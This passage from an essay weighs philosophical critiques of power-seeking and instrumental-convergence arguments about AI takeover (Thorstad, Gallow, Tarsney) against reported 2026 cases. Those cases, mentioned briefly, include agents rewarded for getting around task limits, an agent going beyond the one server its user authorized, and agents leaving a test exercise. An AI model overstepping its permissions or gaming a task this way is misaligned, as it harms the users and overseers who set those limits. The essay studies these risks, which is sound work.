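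"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its result only for optimal policies in finite, fully observable settings, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Its claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is only a conjecture. The paper also notes that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this last concession is more damaging than it looks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and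 the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest claim, which a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish.

He also objects to counting states to predict what agents will want. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine outside it, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland 91 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in every state, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, which also undermines the one-in-ten figure for shutdown.

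Rearranging someone's values also doesn't necessarily produce values they could easily have had. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values describes a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't show that he nearly became that person. The values that matter are the ones an agent's training tends to produce. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also wrote that the theorems describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but with almost no moral understanding.

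The 2026 cases supply some of the information that the theorems leave out. OpenAI had rewarded some agents in training for completing a task by getting around its limits, so at least one training process favored forbidden means. The cases also weaken the reassurance Thorstad takes from models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. But the agent METR quotes also understood its limit, since it knew that its user had authorized only the target server. A model's answer to a question about a plan is weak evidence of what it will do many hours into a task. None of this refutes Thorstad's main point, because breaking into a company to pass a test is very far from seeking control of humanity.

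The philosopher Dmitri Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it is useful. Carlsmith had written that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition." In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow replies that this definition makes the claim true but uninteresting, since birthday candles would also be useful to have if they cost nothing. Being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If an AI system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

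Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two options in a one-off decision, its desires are equally likely to favor either. Over a wider range of decisions, he finds the agent biased only toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even the bias toward keeping present desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

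The milk errand fits OpenAI's agents fairly well. The tasks they discussed on the message board were overwhelmingly ones that no model had solved, which suggests that they looked for other routes mainly when the usual one failed. AISI's runs fit less well, because some agents left the exercise even though they had everything they needed to finish it. Habit, poor judgment or a drive could explain why they left.

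*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between these, concluding that power is useful for most goals but that this often predicts little about what an agent will do. In many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction becomes more useful for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it achieve almost anything. Even then, the agent might not want power badly enough to do terrible things for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy all its rival states, because it gives at least some weight to the people who live there.

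If Tarsney is right, the theory predicts least about agents like those of 2026, which could reach a few dozen servers and had no prospect of controlling much else. In that case, a long run of good behavior by agents with little to gain, like the clean record of the old control software, would not be evidence of whether more powerful agents will have the drives, because we would expect it either way.
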